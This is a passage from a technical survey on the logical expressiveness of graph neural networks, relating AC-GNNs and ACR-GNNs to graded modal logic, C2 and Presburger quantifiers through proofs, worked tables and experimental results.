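Its subformulas are φ1 = Red, φ2 = Blue, φ3 = "has a blue neighbour", φ4 = φ1 ∧ φ3, and φ5, the whole formula. The rules become

x1′ = f( x1 )

x2′ = f( x2 )

x3′ = f( sum of x2 over the neighbours )

x4′ = f( x1 + x3 − 1 )

x5′ = f( (sum of x4 over the neighbours) − 1 )

The test graph is a path p–q–r–s–t in which p and t are blue and q, r and s are red. The formula is true at r, because q and s are both red and each has a blue neighbour. In the table, 10100 stands for the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Coordinates 3 to 5 start at 0.

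| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (blue) | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 |
| q (red) | 10000 | 10100 | 10110 | 10110 |
| r (red) | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 | 10001 |
| s (red) | 10000 | 10100 | 10110 | 10110 |
| t (blue) | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 |

Layer 1 finds the nodes with a blue neighbour, q and s. Layer 2 checks that they are red. In layer 3, node r adds the fourth coordinates of q and s and subtracts 1, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the network accepts r. It rejects p, which has only one suitable neighbour and gets 1 − 1 = 0.

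Now recolour t red. Node s loses its only blue neighbour, and r is one neighbour short:

| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (blue) | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 |
| q (red) | 10000 | 10100 | 10110 | 10110 |
| r (red) | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 |
| s (red) | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 |
| t (red) | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 | 10000 |

In layer 3, node r now gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the network rejects every node.

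The proof uses one layer per subformula, so five here, but layers 4 and 5 change nothing. It guarantees that coordinate i is correct from layer i onwards, though the coordinate can be wrong before that. For example, a coordinate for ¬φ4 would be 1 at every node after the first layer, including q, where it should end up as 0. Later layers correct this, because each one recalculates the coordinate from the current value for φ4.

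The upper cap of f matters when a formula nests one count inside another. If r had a third suitable neighbour, the sum would give 3 − 1 = 2, and without the cap r would count twice in any formula that counts it among another node's neighbours. A ReLU network can produce the cap, since truncated ReLU equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Barceló and colleagues left open whether a function without flat parts, such as the sigmoid, could also work.

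### From a network to a tree

For the converse, suppose an AC-GNN with L layers captures a first-order formula φ(x). We need to show that φ is equivalent to a GML formula. The proof starts from the fact that the network's output at v depends only on a certain tree.

The *L-unravelling* of (G, v) is a tree whose nodes are the walks in G that start at v, have at most L steps and never go straight back along the edge they have just used. An edge joins each walk to its one-step extensions, and each walk has the colour of the node where it ends. The root is the walk with no steps. For a node on a triangle, the 2-unravelling is a path of five nodes with the root in the middle, because walks in opposite directions around the triangle are different nodes of the tree even when they end at the same node of the triangle.

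Running the network on this tree gives the root the same final vector as v has in G. We show by induction on t that if a walk has j steps and ends at u, then after t ≤ L − j layers it has the same vector in the tree as u has in G. At t = 0, both have the vector of their common colour. For a later layer t + 1 ≤ L − j, the walk has fewer than L steps, so the tree contains one neighbour of the walk for each neighbour of u. The neighbour of u from which the walk arrived corresponds to the walk without its last step, and every other neighbour corresponds to an extension. By the claim for t, the walk and u have the same vector, and so do their corresponding neighbours. COM and AGG therefore receive the same inputs in the tree as in G. Taking j = 0 and t = L gives the result for the root.

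The unravelling that Barceló and colleagues define also includes walks that turn straight back. Both versions work for comparing two rooted trees. But if walks may turn back and we read the tree as an undirected graph, each inner node below the root has one more neighbour than the corresponding node in the original graph, so a network can give different answers on the two graphs.

It follows that no AC-GNN separates two nodes whose unravellings agree at every depth. Logicians describe such pairs by *graded bisimulation*, a relation between the nodes of two graphs in which related nodes have the same colour. In addition, if u and u′ are related, then for any k distinct neighbours of either one there are k distinct neighbours of the other, each related to its counterpart. Two pointed graphs are *graded bisimilar* if some graded bisimulation relates their marked nodes. For finite graphs, this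 holds exactly when the marked nodes get equal colours in every round of colour refinement.

For example, colour refinement cannot tell the ring of six red nodes from the two red triangles, and relating every node of one graph to every node of the other satisfies both conditions. So no AC-GNN captures "x lies on a triangle", however many layers it has and whatever functions it uses. Kostylev gives cycles of length five as another example.

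A network may also be unable to express a formula because the formula is not local. Barceló and colleagues give the example "x is red and some node is green", where the green node may be further from x than the network has layers.

### From a tree to a GML formula

If a network captures φ, then φ is *invariant under graded bisimulation*, meaning it has the same truth value at any two graded bisimilar nodes. Otto (2019), in *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation*, proved that, over finite graphs, every first-order formula with this property is equivalent to a GML formula. This finishes the proof. The proof needs the finite version of the theorem because networks run only on finite graphs. De Rijke had proved the corresponding theorem in 2000 for finite and infinite graphs taken together, but left the finite case open.

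Invariance alone does not make φ expressible in GML, since parity is also invariant. A GML formula contains finitely many counting thresholds, so the proof has to find a limit c beyond which the exact number of neighbours does not affect φ. Otto formulates this limit through a two-player game, which is equivalent to colour refinement in which each node counts its neighbours of each colour only up to c. A node's colour after ℓ rounds is its *c-capped colour*. The cap makes the number of such colours finite for fixed c and ℓ. With two initial colours and c = 2, there are at most 2 · 3² = 18 after one round and at most 18 · 3¹⁸, about 7 billion, after two. Each colour is defined by a GML formula, so it is enough to show that, for some c and ℓ, φ has the same truth value at all nodes with the same c-capped colour. Then φ is equivalent to the finite disjunction of the formulas for the colours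 where it is true.

Let q be the nesting depth of the quantifiers in φ, and let ℓ = 2^q − 1. Otto's argument has four steps.

1. Replace the surroundings of v by its unravelling to depth ℓ + 1, and attach copies of G at the ends of the tree so that all walks can continue. The new graph is finite and its root is graded bisimilar to v, so φ has the same truth value at both.
2. At this root, φ depends only on the tree of nodes within ℓ steps. Adding separate components to a graph does not affect graded bisimilarity. We can therefore put q copies of the new graph and q copies of the tree beside it without changing the truth value of φ. After that, q nested quantifiers cannot detect whether the root's own component goes on beyond ℓ steps, because whatever they could find there also exists in one of the copies.
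3. On trees of depth ℓ, a formula with q nested quantifiers can count branches of the same kind only up to some number c, which depends on q, ℓ and the number of colours. So φ has the same truth value at the roots of any two such trees if the roots have the same c-capped colour after ℓ rounds.
4. If two nodes in any two finite graphs have the same c-capped colour after ℓ rounds, then so do the roots from step 1, and φ has the same truth value at both nodes.

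Steps 2 and 3 use the assumption that φ is first-order. For parity, step 3 fails because no c is large enough. Otto's paper treats directed graphs, but Barceló and colleagues remark that the proof also works for undirected ones.

*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2026) corrects a small error in the formulas that define the capped colours. Otto's version counts the neighbours of each kind that v has, but does not exclude neighbours of other kinds. A node with one red neighbour and one blue neighbour would therefore satisfy the formula for a node whose only neighbour is red. Adding a conjunct that requires every neighbour to be of a listed kind fixes this, and the theorem still holds.

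Soeteman and colleagues note that the theorem about AC-GNNs still holds if *monadic second-order logic* replaces first-order logic. This logic adds quantifiers over sets of nodes, so it can express "some path leads from x to a blue node". AC-GNNs cannot express any of the classifiers that these quantifiers add.

### Networks that count only up to a limit

We cannot tell from an architecture's description whether its classifiers are first-order. As Kostylev points out, the theorem characterises a class of networks that has no syntactic definition. Cuenca Grau and colleagues replace the assumption about the classifier with one about the aggregation function. They call a function of multisets *k-bounded* if lowering every multiplicity above k to k does not change its value. A *bounded GNN* is one whose aggregation and readout functions are all k-bounded for some k.

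The entrywise maximum is 1-bounded, since it ignores repetitions. Adding up the k largest values in each entry is k-bounded, because copies of a value beyond the k-th cannot change the k largest. For the vectors (3, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 4), the maximum is (3, 4) and the sum of the two largest values in each entry is (5, 8). Ordinary summation, which gives (7, 10), is unbounded, and so is the mean.

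In a bounded AC-GNN with L layers, nodes with the same k-capped colour after L rounds get the same vector. The network therefore accepts exactly the nodes whose capped colours belong to some finite set, and the disjunction of the formulas for those colours is a GML formula for its classifier. This argument does not assume that the classifier is first-order. Conversely, the construction of a network from a formula still works if the network adds only the n largest values, where n is the largest threshold in the formula. The coordinates are 0 or 1, so this sum is the number of suitable neighbours capped at n, which is enough for the counting rule.

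With the same method, Cuenca Grau and colleagues match six kinds of bounded network exactly to logics:

| Information that a layer aggregates | Logic if counts go up to some k | Logic if repetitions do not count |
|---|---|---|
| neighbours | GML | modal logic (GML with only the threshold 1) |
| neighbours, and all nodes through a readout | GML with "at least k nodes in the graph satisfy…" | modal logic with "some node in the graph satisfies…" |
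| neighbours, and separately non-neighbours | C2 | first-order logic with two variables and no counting |

So a bounded readout is not enough for C2. The formula "x has exactly k non-neighbours" is in C2, and a network with unbounded sums can compute it by taking the number of nodes and subtracting the number of neighbours and one for x itself. This subtraction does not work with capped counts, because a readout capped at 50 returns 50 for both a graph of 100 nodes and a graph of 101. The layers in the last row avoid the problem by aggregating over the non-neighbours directly.

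Unlike assuming that the classifier is first-order, bounding the counts gives an exact match, in which every network in the class has a formula. The bound can also be seen in the architecture. AC-GNNs lose no first-order classifiers under this restriction, because by the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, any first-order classifier that a sum network computes is in GML, so a bounded network computes it too. They do lose every classifier that compares unlimited counts, such as "more red than blue neighbours", and the result does not apply directly to the sum and mean networks that people use.

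With a readout, unbounded networks can compute first-order classifiers that bounded ones cannot, and C2 cannot express some of these. Luo and Virtema (2026), in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, conclude that when the logic has no arithmetic, bounded counting is generally a more suitable restriction than first-order expressibility. Cuenca Grau and colleagues leave open for which classes of networks the two restrictions give the same classifiers.

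Floating-point arithmetic gives another reason to consider bounded networks. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a machine adds floating-point numbers in increasing order, extra copies of a number beyond some constant do not change the result. With three significant digits, for example, a sum of 1s never gets past 1000, because 1001 rounds back to 1000. A sum network that adds in this way is therefore bounded, but the constant is so large that this has little effect on graphs of ordinary size. In the common 32-bit format, a sum of 1s stops only at 16,777,216. Below that, the network still compares counts as if it were unbounded, and a GML formula that matched it exactly would be far too long to write down.

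### Properties that survive when the graph grows

The sum need not be bounded if the classifier has a suitable form of monotonicity. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, consider AC-GNNs with arbitrary functions whose "yes" answers survive certain changes to the graph. A node may have several labels here, or none. The three kinds of change are progressively more drastic:

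| Changes that never turn a "yes" into a "no" | Logic | Matching architecture |
|---|---|---|
| adding new nodes, with any edges to the old ones (*embedding*) | GML with negation only in front of labels | monotonic network after a step that recodes each node's labels |
| also adding edges and labels to old nodes (*injective homomorphism*) | GML without negation | monotonic network |
| also merging nodes (*homomorphism*) | modal logic without negation | monotonic network that aggregates by maximum |

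A network is *monotonic* if larger inputs, or additional neighbours, never decrease the output of AGG or COM. Simple networks with non-negative weight matrices and truncated ReLU are enough for all three rows. The last row agrees with an earlier theorem, presented by Kostylev, that monotonic networks with maximum aggregation correspond to unions of tree-shaped database queries.

Monotonic networks cannot express properties that take sum networks beyond first-order logic, such as "an even number of neighbours" or "more red neighbours than blue", because adding a neighbour can make these properties false. To construct a finite formula for a monotonic classifier, the proof uses a theorem about trees. In any infinite sequence of rooted trees of height at most L, some tree embeds into a later one, with root going to root. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove this by induction on the height, treating a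 tree as the sequence of its branches. It follows that only finitely many of the trees a classifier accepts are minimal. Each minimal tree has a formula, and the disjunction of these formulas defines the classifier. For "at least three red neighbours", a minimal tree is a root with three red children.

On undirected graphs, though, the link between preservation and logic fails for the first two rows. The proof assumes that a network gives the same answer on a graph and on its unravelling, but the unravelling it uses includes walks that turn straight back. One counterexample is the classifier that accepts v when some three-step walk from v reaches a blue node without ever going straight back. Adding nodes, edges or labels cannot destroy such a walk. A GML formula defines this classifier, so an AC-GNN computes it. The formula can first determine whether v has blue neighbours and then discount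 v where necessary.

But no GML formula with negation only in front of labels defines the classifier. Take a path 1–2–3–4 in which only node 4 is blue. The classifier is true at node 1 and false at node 3, because the walks from node 3 end at node 4 after one step and at node 1 after two. Node 3 has the same labels as node 1, and its neighbours include node 1's only neighbour, so every such formula that is true at node 1 is also true at node 3.

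The theorem holds as stated for directed graphs in which each node aggregates over the nodes its edges point to. The row on homomorphisms also holds for undirected graphs. The match between the logics and the monotonic architectures is also unaffected. In the counterexample, a monotonic network gives node 3 a vector at least as large as node 1's in every layer, so it cannot accept node 1 and reject node 3.

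## What does a summary of the whole graph add?

No AC-GNN can express "some node in the graph is red", because the only red node may be more edges away from a given node than the network has layers. More layers would help on a path, but in a graph with two nodes and no edges, the colour of one node never reaches the other, even if the number of layers grows with the graph, as Barceló and colleagues point out.

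With a global readout, one layer is enough to check whether the graph has a red node. The sum of all start vectors contains the number of red nodes, and truncated ReLU turns this number into 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

### From C2 formulas to networks with readout

For every C2 formula with one free variable, Barceló and colleagues construct a simple ACR-GNN that captures it. As in their construction for GML, each subformula has its own coordinate. But a C2 quantifier can range over all nodes, and the formula inside it can set different conditions for neighbours and non-neighbours.

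A subformula that starts with a quantifier has at most one free variable, because C2 has only two variables and the quantifier binds one of them. On undirected graphs, the only basic conditions that involve both x and y are E(x, y) and x = y. These conditions sort the nodes into three groups relative to x: x itself, its neighbours, and all others. Every C2 quantifier reduces to counts over these groups. For example, "at least two nodes are red neighbours or blue non-neighbours of x" is true if x has two red neighbours, two blue non-neighbours, or one of each. Lutz, Sattler and Wolter proved a result of this kind in 2001 for the logic without counting, and Barceló and colleagues observe that the proof extends to counting.

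The network needs one rule for each combination of groups. Let *own* be the node's coordinate for the subformula φj, *near* the sum of this coordinate over its neighbours, and *all* the sum over the whole graph. With truncated ReLU as f, the rules for "at least N of these nodes satisfy φj" include:

| Nodes that the quantifier counts | New value of the coordinate |
|---|---|
| neighbours of x | f( near − N + 1 ) |
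| x and its neighbours | f( own + near − N + 1 ) |
| all nodes | f( all − N + 1 ) |
| all nodes except x | f( all − own − N + 1 ) |
| all nodes except x and its neighbours | f( all − own − near − N + 1 ) |

The second layer of the five-node example at the start used the last rule with N = 1.

This construction may need a readout in many layers, but a single readout in the last layer is also enough if the network need not be simple. The earlier layers then encode the surroundings of each node as a product of primes. If the colours are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a node of colour c gets 2 to the power c, times 3 for each neighbour of colour 0, 5 for each neighbour of colour 1, 7 for each neighbour of colour 2, and so on. On the five-node graph, with red as 0 and blue as 1, nodes a, b and d get 3 · 5 = 15, c gets 2 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 54, and e gets 3. Prime factorisation is unique, so different surroundings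 never share a number, however many neighbours a node has. The readout collects the numbers of all nodes, and the last combination function decodes them and evaluates the formula.

### The experiments of 2020

Barceló and colleagues also tested whether training finds such networks. They used synthetic graphs with five colours: 5,000 training graphs and 500 test graphs with 50 to 100 nodes each, and another 500 test graphs with 100 to 200 nodes. The first task was the formula "x is red and some node is blue", and half of the graphs contained no blue node. Some graphs were paths, with all blue nodes in one half and all red nodes in the other. Others were random graphs. The comparison included GIN (graph isomorphism network), an AC architecture that Xu and colleagues had designed to match colour refinement. The table gives the share of test nodes that each network classified correctly:

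| Network | Paths, same size | Paths, larger | Random graphs, same size | Random graphs, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GNN, 7 layers | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| GIN, 7 layers | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
| ACR-GNN, 1 layer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On average 18 of 75 nodes satisfied the formula, so a classifier that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of about 0.76. The AC-GNN did better on random graphs because most nodes are only a few steps apart. It reached 0.995 on random graphs with twice as many edges as nodes, although no AC-GNN expresses the formula. High accuracy on such graphs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the property.

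The second task used nested formulas on dense random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, and 51 to 60 nodes in the test set of larger graphs. Formula α1 is "between 8 and 10 blue nodes are not neighbours of x". Formula α2 is "between 10 and 20 nodes that satisfy α1 are not neighbours of x", and α3 is "between 10 and 30 nodes that satisfy α2 are not neighbours of x". In each cell of the table, the first number is the accuracy on graphs of the training size and the second is the accuracy on larger graphs. The last row follows from the share of nodes that satisfied each formula.

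| Classifier | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GNN | 0.826 / 0.671 | 0.695 / 0.667 | 0.636 / 0.632 |
| Readout in the last layer only, 2 layers | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.860 / 0.694 | 0.775 / 0.770 |
| ACR-GNN, 3 layers | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.902 / 0.836 | 0.802 / 0.748 |
| Best constant answer | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.77 |

For each of these formulas, some ACR-GNN computes it perfectly, but training found such a network only for α1. On the larger graphs for α3, even the best network scored 0.773, no better than always answering "no". More readouts helped with α2, although one readout is enough in theory.

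On a benchmark of real protein interactions, readouts did not help. The best AC-GNN reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.5, compared with 95.4 for the best ACR-GNN.

### A first-order property outside C2

Barceló and colleagues left open the converse, that every first-order formula captured by some ACR-GNN is equivalent to a formula in C2. The corresponding statement for AC-GNNs and GML is true. Several groups tried to settle the question, which stayed open for five years. Hauke and Wałęga (2026) proved that the converse is false in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C^2*. They first released the result in August 2025.

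The counterexample on directed graphs is the property that the edges form a *strict linear order*, meaning that the nodes can be arranged in a row so that an edge leads from u to w exactly when u comes before w. On graphs without loops, two conditions define this property in first-order logic. The graph must be *total*, so that an edge joins every two different nodes in at least one direction, and *transitive*, so that E(x, y) and E(y, z) together imply E(x, z). Transitivity as written uses three variables. Because the property concerns the whole graph, a node classifier for it accepts either every node or none.

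Message passing cannot check transitivity directly, but Hauke and Wałęga replace it with a condition on degrees. A finite graph without loops is a strict linear order exactly when it is total and no two nodes have the same number of outgoing edges. If a graph with n nodes meets this condition, then for each number from 0 to n − 1, exactly one node has that many outgoing edges. Because the graph is total, the node with 0 outgoing edges must receive an edge from every other node. The node with 1 outgoing edge therefore points only to that node, so all remaining nodes must point to it. Continuing in this way, each node points to exactly the nodes with fewer outgoing edges than itself, so the graph is a strict linear order. The same argument works for incoming edges, which the network uses.

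The network has three layers. In the first, a node with n incoming edges gets the number 10ⁿ. In the second, each node keeps this number and adds up the numbers of the nodes that point to it. On the order p, q, r, s this gives:

| Node | Edges come from | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | no node | 1 | 0 |
| q | p | 10 | 1 |
| r | p, q | 100 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| s | p, q, r | 1000 | 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 |

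The third layer is a readout that accepts if all first values are different and every node with first value 10ⁿ has a second value of n ones, or (10ⁿ − 1)/9. Together, these conditions mean that for each k < n, a node with first value 10ⁿ receives exactly one edge from a node with k incoming edges, which makes the graph total.

Both checks are necessary. If the edge from p to s is reversed, both p and q have one incoming edge, so the first values repeat. Take three nodes u, v and w with edges from u to w, v to w and w to v. This graph is not total, since no edge joins u and v. Its first values are 1, 10 and 100, all different, but v has the second value 100 where it should have 1.

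### Why no C2 formula works

To prove that C2 cannot define linear orders, Hauke and Wałęga introduce a version of 1-WL that counts each colour only up to a limit c. It resembles the capped colouring in the proof for GML but also counts non-neighbours. For each node in a directed graph, the algorithm sorts the other nodes into four groups: those joined to it by edges in both directions, those with only an edge to it, those with only an edge from it, and those with no edge to or from it. Two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas with nesting depth at most ℓ and counting thresholds at most c.

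Every C2 formula has some depth ℓ and some largest threshold c, so for each ℓ and c we only need to find a linear order and another graph that the bounded algorithm cannot tell apart. We start with a linear order on the positions −n, …, n, where n = ℓc + 1, and reverse the edge from −1 to 1. The result is not a linear order, because it contains the cycle −1 → 0 → 1 → −1.

With ℓ = 2 and c = 2, the order has eleven nodes, from −5 to 5. The first round distinguishes only the nodes with fewer than two nodes before or after them (−5, −4, 4 and 5) and gives −3 to 3 the same colour. The second round also distinguishes −3, −2, 2 and 3, because they have fewer than two nodes of that colour on one side, but −1, 0 and 1 still share a colour. Reversing the edge between −1 and 1 changes how many nodes point to them, but every count that changes is at least 2 both before and after the reversal, so the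 algorithm gives the same colours in both graphs.

A network without a cap sees the difference at once. In the altered graph, −1, 0 and 1 all have five incoming edges, so three nodes get the first value 100,000 and the network rejects. A C2 formula with thresholds above 5 could do the same on eleven nodes, but it would fail on some longer order. To exclude equal numbers of outgoing edges on graphs of every size, we need

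¬∃≥2 x ∃=i y E(x, y)

for every i, where ∃=i means "exactly i". This is an infinite conjunction of C2 formulas. Linear orders are therefore definable in first-order logic and in infinitary C2, but not in C2. This cannot happen with GML. By Otto's theorem, every first-order formula that is equivalent to an infinitary GML formula is also equivalent to an ordinary one.

### Directions in an undirected graph

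The open question concerned undirected graphs, so Hauke and Wałęga encode each directed edge as an undirected path. The original nodes get colour 1. An edge from u to w becomes a path through two new nodes, with colour 2 next to u and colour 3 next to w, so the colours show the edge's direction. The order on p, q, r and s has six edges, so its encoding has 4 + 2 · 6 = 16 nodes.

A five-layer network recognises these encodings. Its first layer gives each colour-1 node the number 10ʲ, where j is its number of colour-2 neighbours, which equals its number of outgoing edges in the original graph. The next three layers send these numbers back along the paths, from the end of each edge to its start. When several numbers are combined, a digit of the result is 1 if it is 1 in any of them. On the encoded order, p, q, r and s then have the pairs (1000, 111), (100, 11), (10, 1) and (1, 0). A readout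 in the fifth layer checks that for all i < j below the number of colour-1 nodes, some node with j outgoing edges points to a node with i outgoing edges. Separate coordinates check that the coloured paths have the right form, which a C2 formula can express. The argument that no C2 formula defines the encodings is the same as for directed graphs, except that the path between −1 and 1 is reversed.

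### Sums are enough if the combination step can do anything

In their paper on aggregation functions, Hauke and Wałęga show that ACR-GNNs with sum aggregation and sum readout have exactly the expressive power of infinitary C2 when COM and the final decision may be any functions. They are therefore as powerful as ACR-GNNs with arbitrary aggregation.

The proof has to recover a whole multiset of colours from a single sum. Its first two layers give every node the number N of nodes in the graph. A node with colour number a then sends (N + 1)ᵃ. With nine nodes the base is 10, and the multiset 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 has the sum

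10 + 3 · 100 + 2 · 10,000 = 20310

From right to left, the digits stand for one node of colour 1, three of colour 2, none of colour 3 and two of colour 4. No digit can overflow, because at most N nodes contribute to a sum. The network computes the base from the size of the graph, whereas the decimal construction for the separation theorem fixed it in the weights. An AC-GNN cannot compute the base this way. The earlier example of a neighbour with more neighbours than v shows that an AC-GNN with sum aggregation cannot express all of infinitary GML, even if COM is arbitrary.

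COM numbers the next round of colours by raising N + 1 to the power 2ˢ · 3ᵗ · 5ʳ, where s is the node's own value, t is the sum over its neighbours and r is the sum over all nodes. If t is 20310, the factor 3ᵗ alone has 9,691 digits, and it is only part of the exponent, so no computer could store the result after even one round. The theorem describes a limit on what message passing with readout can express, and no usable network computes in anything like this way.

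The theorem also cannot hold for simple networks with rational weights. An algorithm can compute the output of any such network, but infinitary C2 defines classifiers that no algorithm can decide. The linear-order network is also outside this class, since it computes 10ⁿ and its readout compares every pair of nodes. Its first layer overflows at a node with 39 incoming edges in the common 32-bit format, whose largest number is about 3.4 · 10³⁸. Hauke and Wałęga still wrote in their paper on aggregation that the proof requires a non-simple network.

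### Simple networks also exceed C2

Funk and Kojelis have since removed this restriction. They prove that simple ACR-GNNs with ReLU and sums express first-order properties outside C2, on both directed and undirected graphs. For directed graphs they again use linear orders, but recognise them by counting edges and two-step walks. A graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 walks of two steps.

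The number of two-step walks with v in the middle is the number of edges into v times the number of edges out of v. For a fixed number of edges, the total over all nodes is small when nodes with many outgoing edges have few incoming ones. The rearrangement inequality makes this precise, together with the Gale–Ryser theorem, which determines which lists of incoming and outgoing degrees can occur together. With n(n − 1)/2 edges, the minimum is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. A graph reaches it only if the outgoing degrees are n − 1, …, 0 and the matching incoming degrees are 0, …, n − 1, and only the linear order has these degrees.

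The table compares the order p, q, r, s with the graph in which the edge from p to s is reversed. The number of two-step walks from v is the total number of outgoing edges of the nodes that v points to.

| Node | Order: outgoing edges | Order: two-step walks | Reversed: outgoing edges | Reversed: two-step walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| q | 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
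| r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

For n = 4 the required totals are 6 and 4, so only the linear order passes. A simple network can do this check in six layers. The first gives each node the value 1, the second counts outgoing edges and reads out n, and the third and fourth produce the totals. Repeated readouts turn n into n² and n³, from which linear maps compute (n² − n)/2 and (n³ − 3n² + 2n)/6. The fifth layer applies ReLU to the difference between each actual and required total, taken in both directions, and the sixth adds up the results, giving 0 exactly when the graph is a linear order.

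For undirected graphs, Funk and Kojelis split each node v into a source, a sink and a third node joined to both. An edge from v to u becomes an undirected edge between the source of v and the sink of u. They need this new encoding because a graph can contain several of Hauke and Wałęga's coloured paths from one node to another, which would distort the walk counts.

Simple ACR-GNNs thus express more first-order classifiers than C2 does, using numbers that stay below about n³. On 100 nodes these are at most a million, whereas Hauke and Wałęga's network needs numbers as large as 10⁹⁹. The check must still be exact, because a linear order on 101 nodes has 166,650 two-step walks and reversing one edge between nodes two places apart adds 2. A relative error of one part in 80,000 in a trained weight could hide this difference. The construction also passes unbounded counts from layer to layer, so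 it does not carry over to truncated ReLU.

### Graphs where the extra power disappears

Linear orders contain nodes with very many edges, unlike molecules or road networks. Funk and Kojelis show that the extra power depends on such nodes. If every node has at most some fixed number of neighbours, the first-order classifiers that ACR-GNNs capture are exactly those of GML with the additional quantifier "at least k nodes in the graph satisfy…". On such graphs C2 is no stronger than this logic. To count the non-neighbours of x that have some property, a formula in this logic can first determine how many neighbours of x have it, which leaves finitely many cases, and then count the nodes with that property in the whole graph.

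The same logic captures the first-order properties these networks can express on graphs of any degree if the aggregation over neighbours is bounded, even when the readout can be any function. An unbounded readout therefore lets a network express more first-order properties only if the network also counts neighbours without limit.

Otto's method for GML does not work here, because it copies parts of the graph, and a readout would count the copies. Funk and Kojelis instead keep the nodes and move edges. If v points to w but not to w′, and the two have the same capped colour, then redirecting the edge from w to w′ changes no colours. If v already points to c nodes of one colour, adding an edge from v to another node of that colour changes no colours either. These moves make the graph so regular that a first-order formula with q nested quantifiers can count the nodes of each colour only up to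 q + c − 1. Funk and Kojelis state the result for undirected graphs too, but the proof as written covers only directed ones. In an undirected graph, redirecting the edge also takes a neighbour away from w and gives one to w′, which can change their colours.

No known logic describes exactly which first-order properties simple ACR-GNNs with sums capture on all graphs. Funk and Kojelis also leave open the case where the sum over neighbours is unbounded but the readout is bounded.

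## How does Presburger logic capture networks with a capped activation function?

A single layer can decide whether a node has more red than blue neighbours. It subtracts the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones and applies truncated ReLU, written f below. The result is 1 if the difference is positive and 0 otherwise. No first-order formula defines this classifier, and Schwarzentruber shows how to prove this with a game.

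For this classifier, the game is played on two stars with red centres. One centre has r red and r blue leaves, and the other has r + 1 red and r blue leaves, so the classifier labels the two centres differently. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, start with the centres as a matched pair. In each of r rounds, Spoiler picks a node in either star and Duplicator picks one in the other. Duplicator wins if the matched nodes always agree on colours, on edges, and on which picks repeat an earlier node. If Duplicator has a winning strategy, the two centres satisfy the same first-order formulas with quantifiers nested at most r deep.

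Duplicator has a winning strategy here, which is to answer each leaf with a leaf of the same colour, choosing a new leaf whenever Spoiler does. Each star has at least r leaves of each colour, so Duplicator does not run out within r rounds. Every first-order formula has some nesting depth r, so it gives a wrong answer on at least one such star.

Counting quantifiers cannot help, because each compares one count with a fixed number, while this classifier compares two counts that can both be arbitrarily large.

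### Arithmetic on counts

*Presburger arithmetic* is first-order logic over the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide which of its statements are true. It can express order, since x ≤ y means ∃z (x + z = y). Multiplying by a fixed number is repeated addition, so 3x + 2y ≥ 7 is a Presburger condition, but x · y = z is not. Divisibility by a fixed number also needs only addition. For example, "x is even" means ∃k (x = k + k). Lu and Tan (2022), in *On two-variable guarded fragment logic with expressive local Presburger constraints*, likewise define n and m as congruent modulo d if n + k·d = m + l·d for some natural numbers k and l.

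Ginsburg and Spanier proved that every set defined by a Presburger formula is a finite union of sets, each obtained by starting from one vector and adding some fixed vectors any number of times. For example, the pairs (r, b) with r > b are those obtained by starting from (1, 0) and adding (1, 0) and (1, 1) any number of times.

A *Presburger quantifier* applies this arithmetic to numbers of nodes. Bednarczyk, Orłowska and colleagues (2021), in *On Classical Decidable Logics extended with Percentage Quantifiers and Arithmetics*, studied such quantifiers over neighbours because first-order logic cannot express even simple statistical conditions, such as a candidate having at least 51 per cent of the votes. In the form that Benedikt and colleagues use, a Presburger quantifier is a condition

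λ₁ · #y[φ₁(x, y)] + … + λₖ · #y[φₖ(x, y)] ⊛ δ

Here #y[φ(x, y)] is the number of nodes y for which φ(x, y) is true. The coefficients λ₁, …, λₖ and the constant δ are integers, and ⊛ is one of =, ≠, ≤, ≥, < and >.

The logic MP2, short for two-variable modal logic with Presburger quantifiers, has formulas with one free variable. They are the colours, the combinations of MP2 formulas by ¬ and ∧, and the Presburger quantifiers in which every count has the form

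#y[ε(x, y) ∧ φ(y)]

where φ is an MP2 formula and the *guard* ε is E(x, y), E(y, x) or ⊤, which is always true. On a directed graph, these guards select the nodes that x points to, the nodes that point to x, and all nodes. On an undirected graph, the two edge guards both select the neighbours. *Local MP2* leaves out the guard ⊤, and *outgoing-only MP2* leaves out E(y, x). Some examples on undirected graphs:

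| Condition on x | Formula |
|---|---|
| at least k neighbours satisfy φ | #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ(y)] ≥ k |
| more red than blue neighbours | #y[E(x, y) ∧ Red(y)] − #y[E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y)] ≥ 1 |
| exactly half of the neighbours are red | 2 · #y[E(x, y) ∧ Red(y)] − #y[E(x, y)] = 0 |
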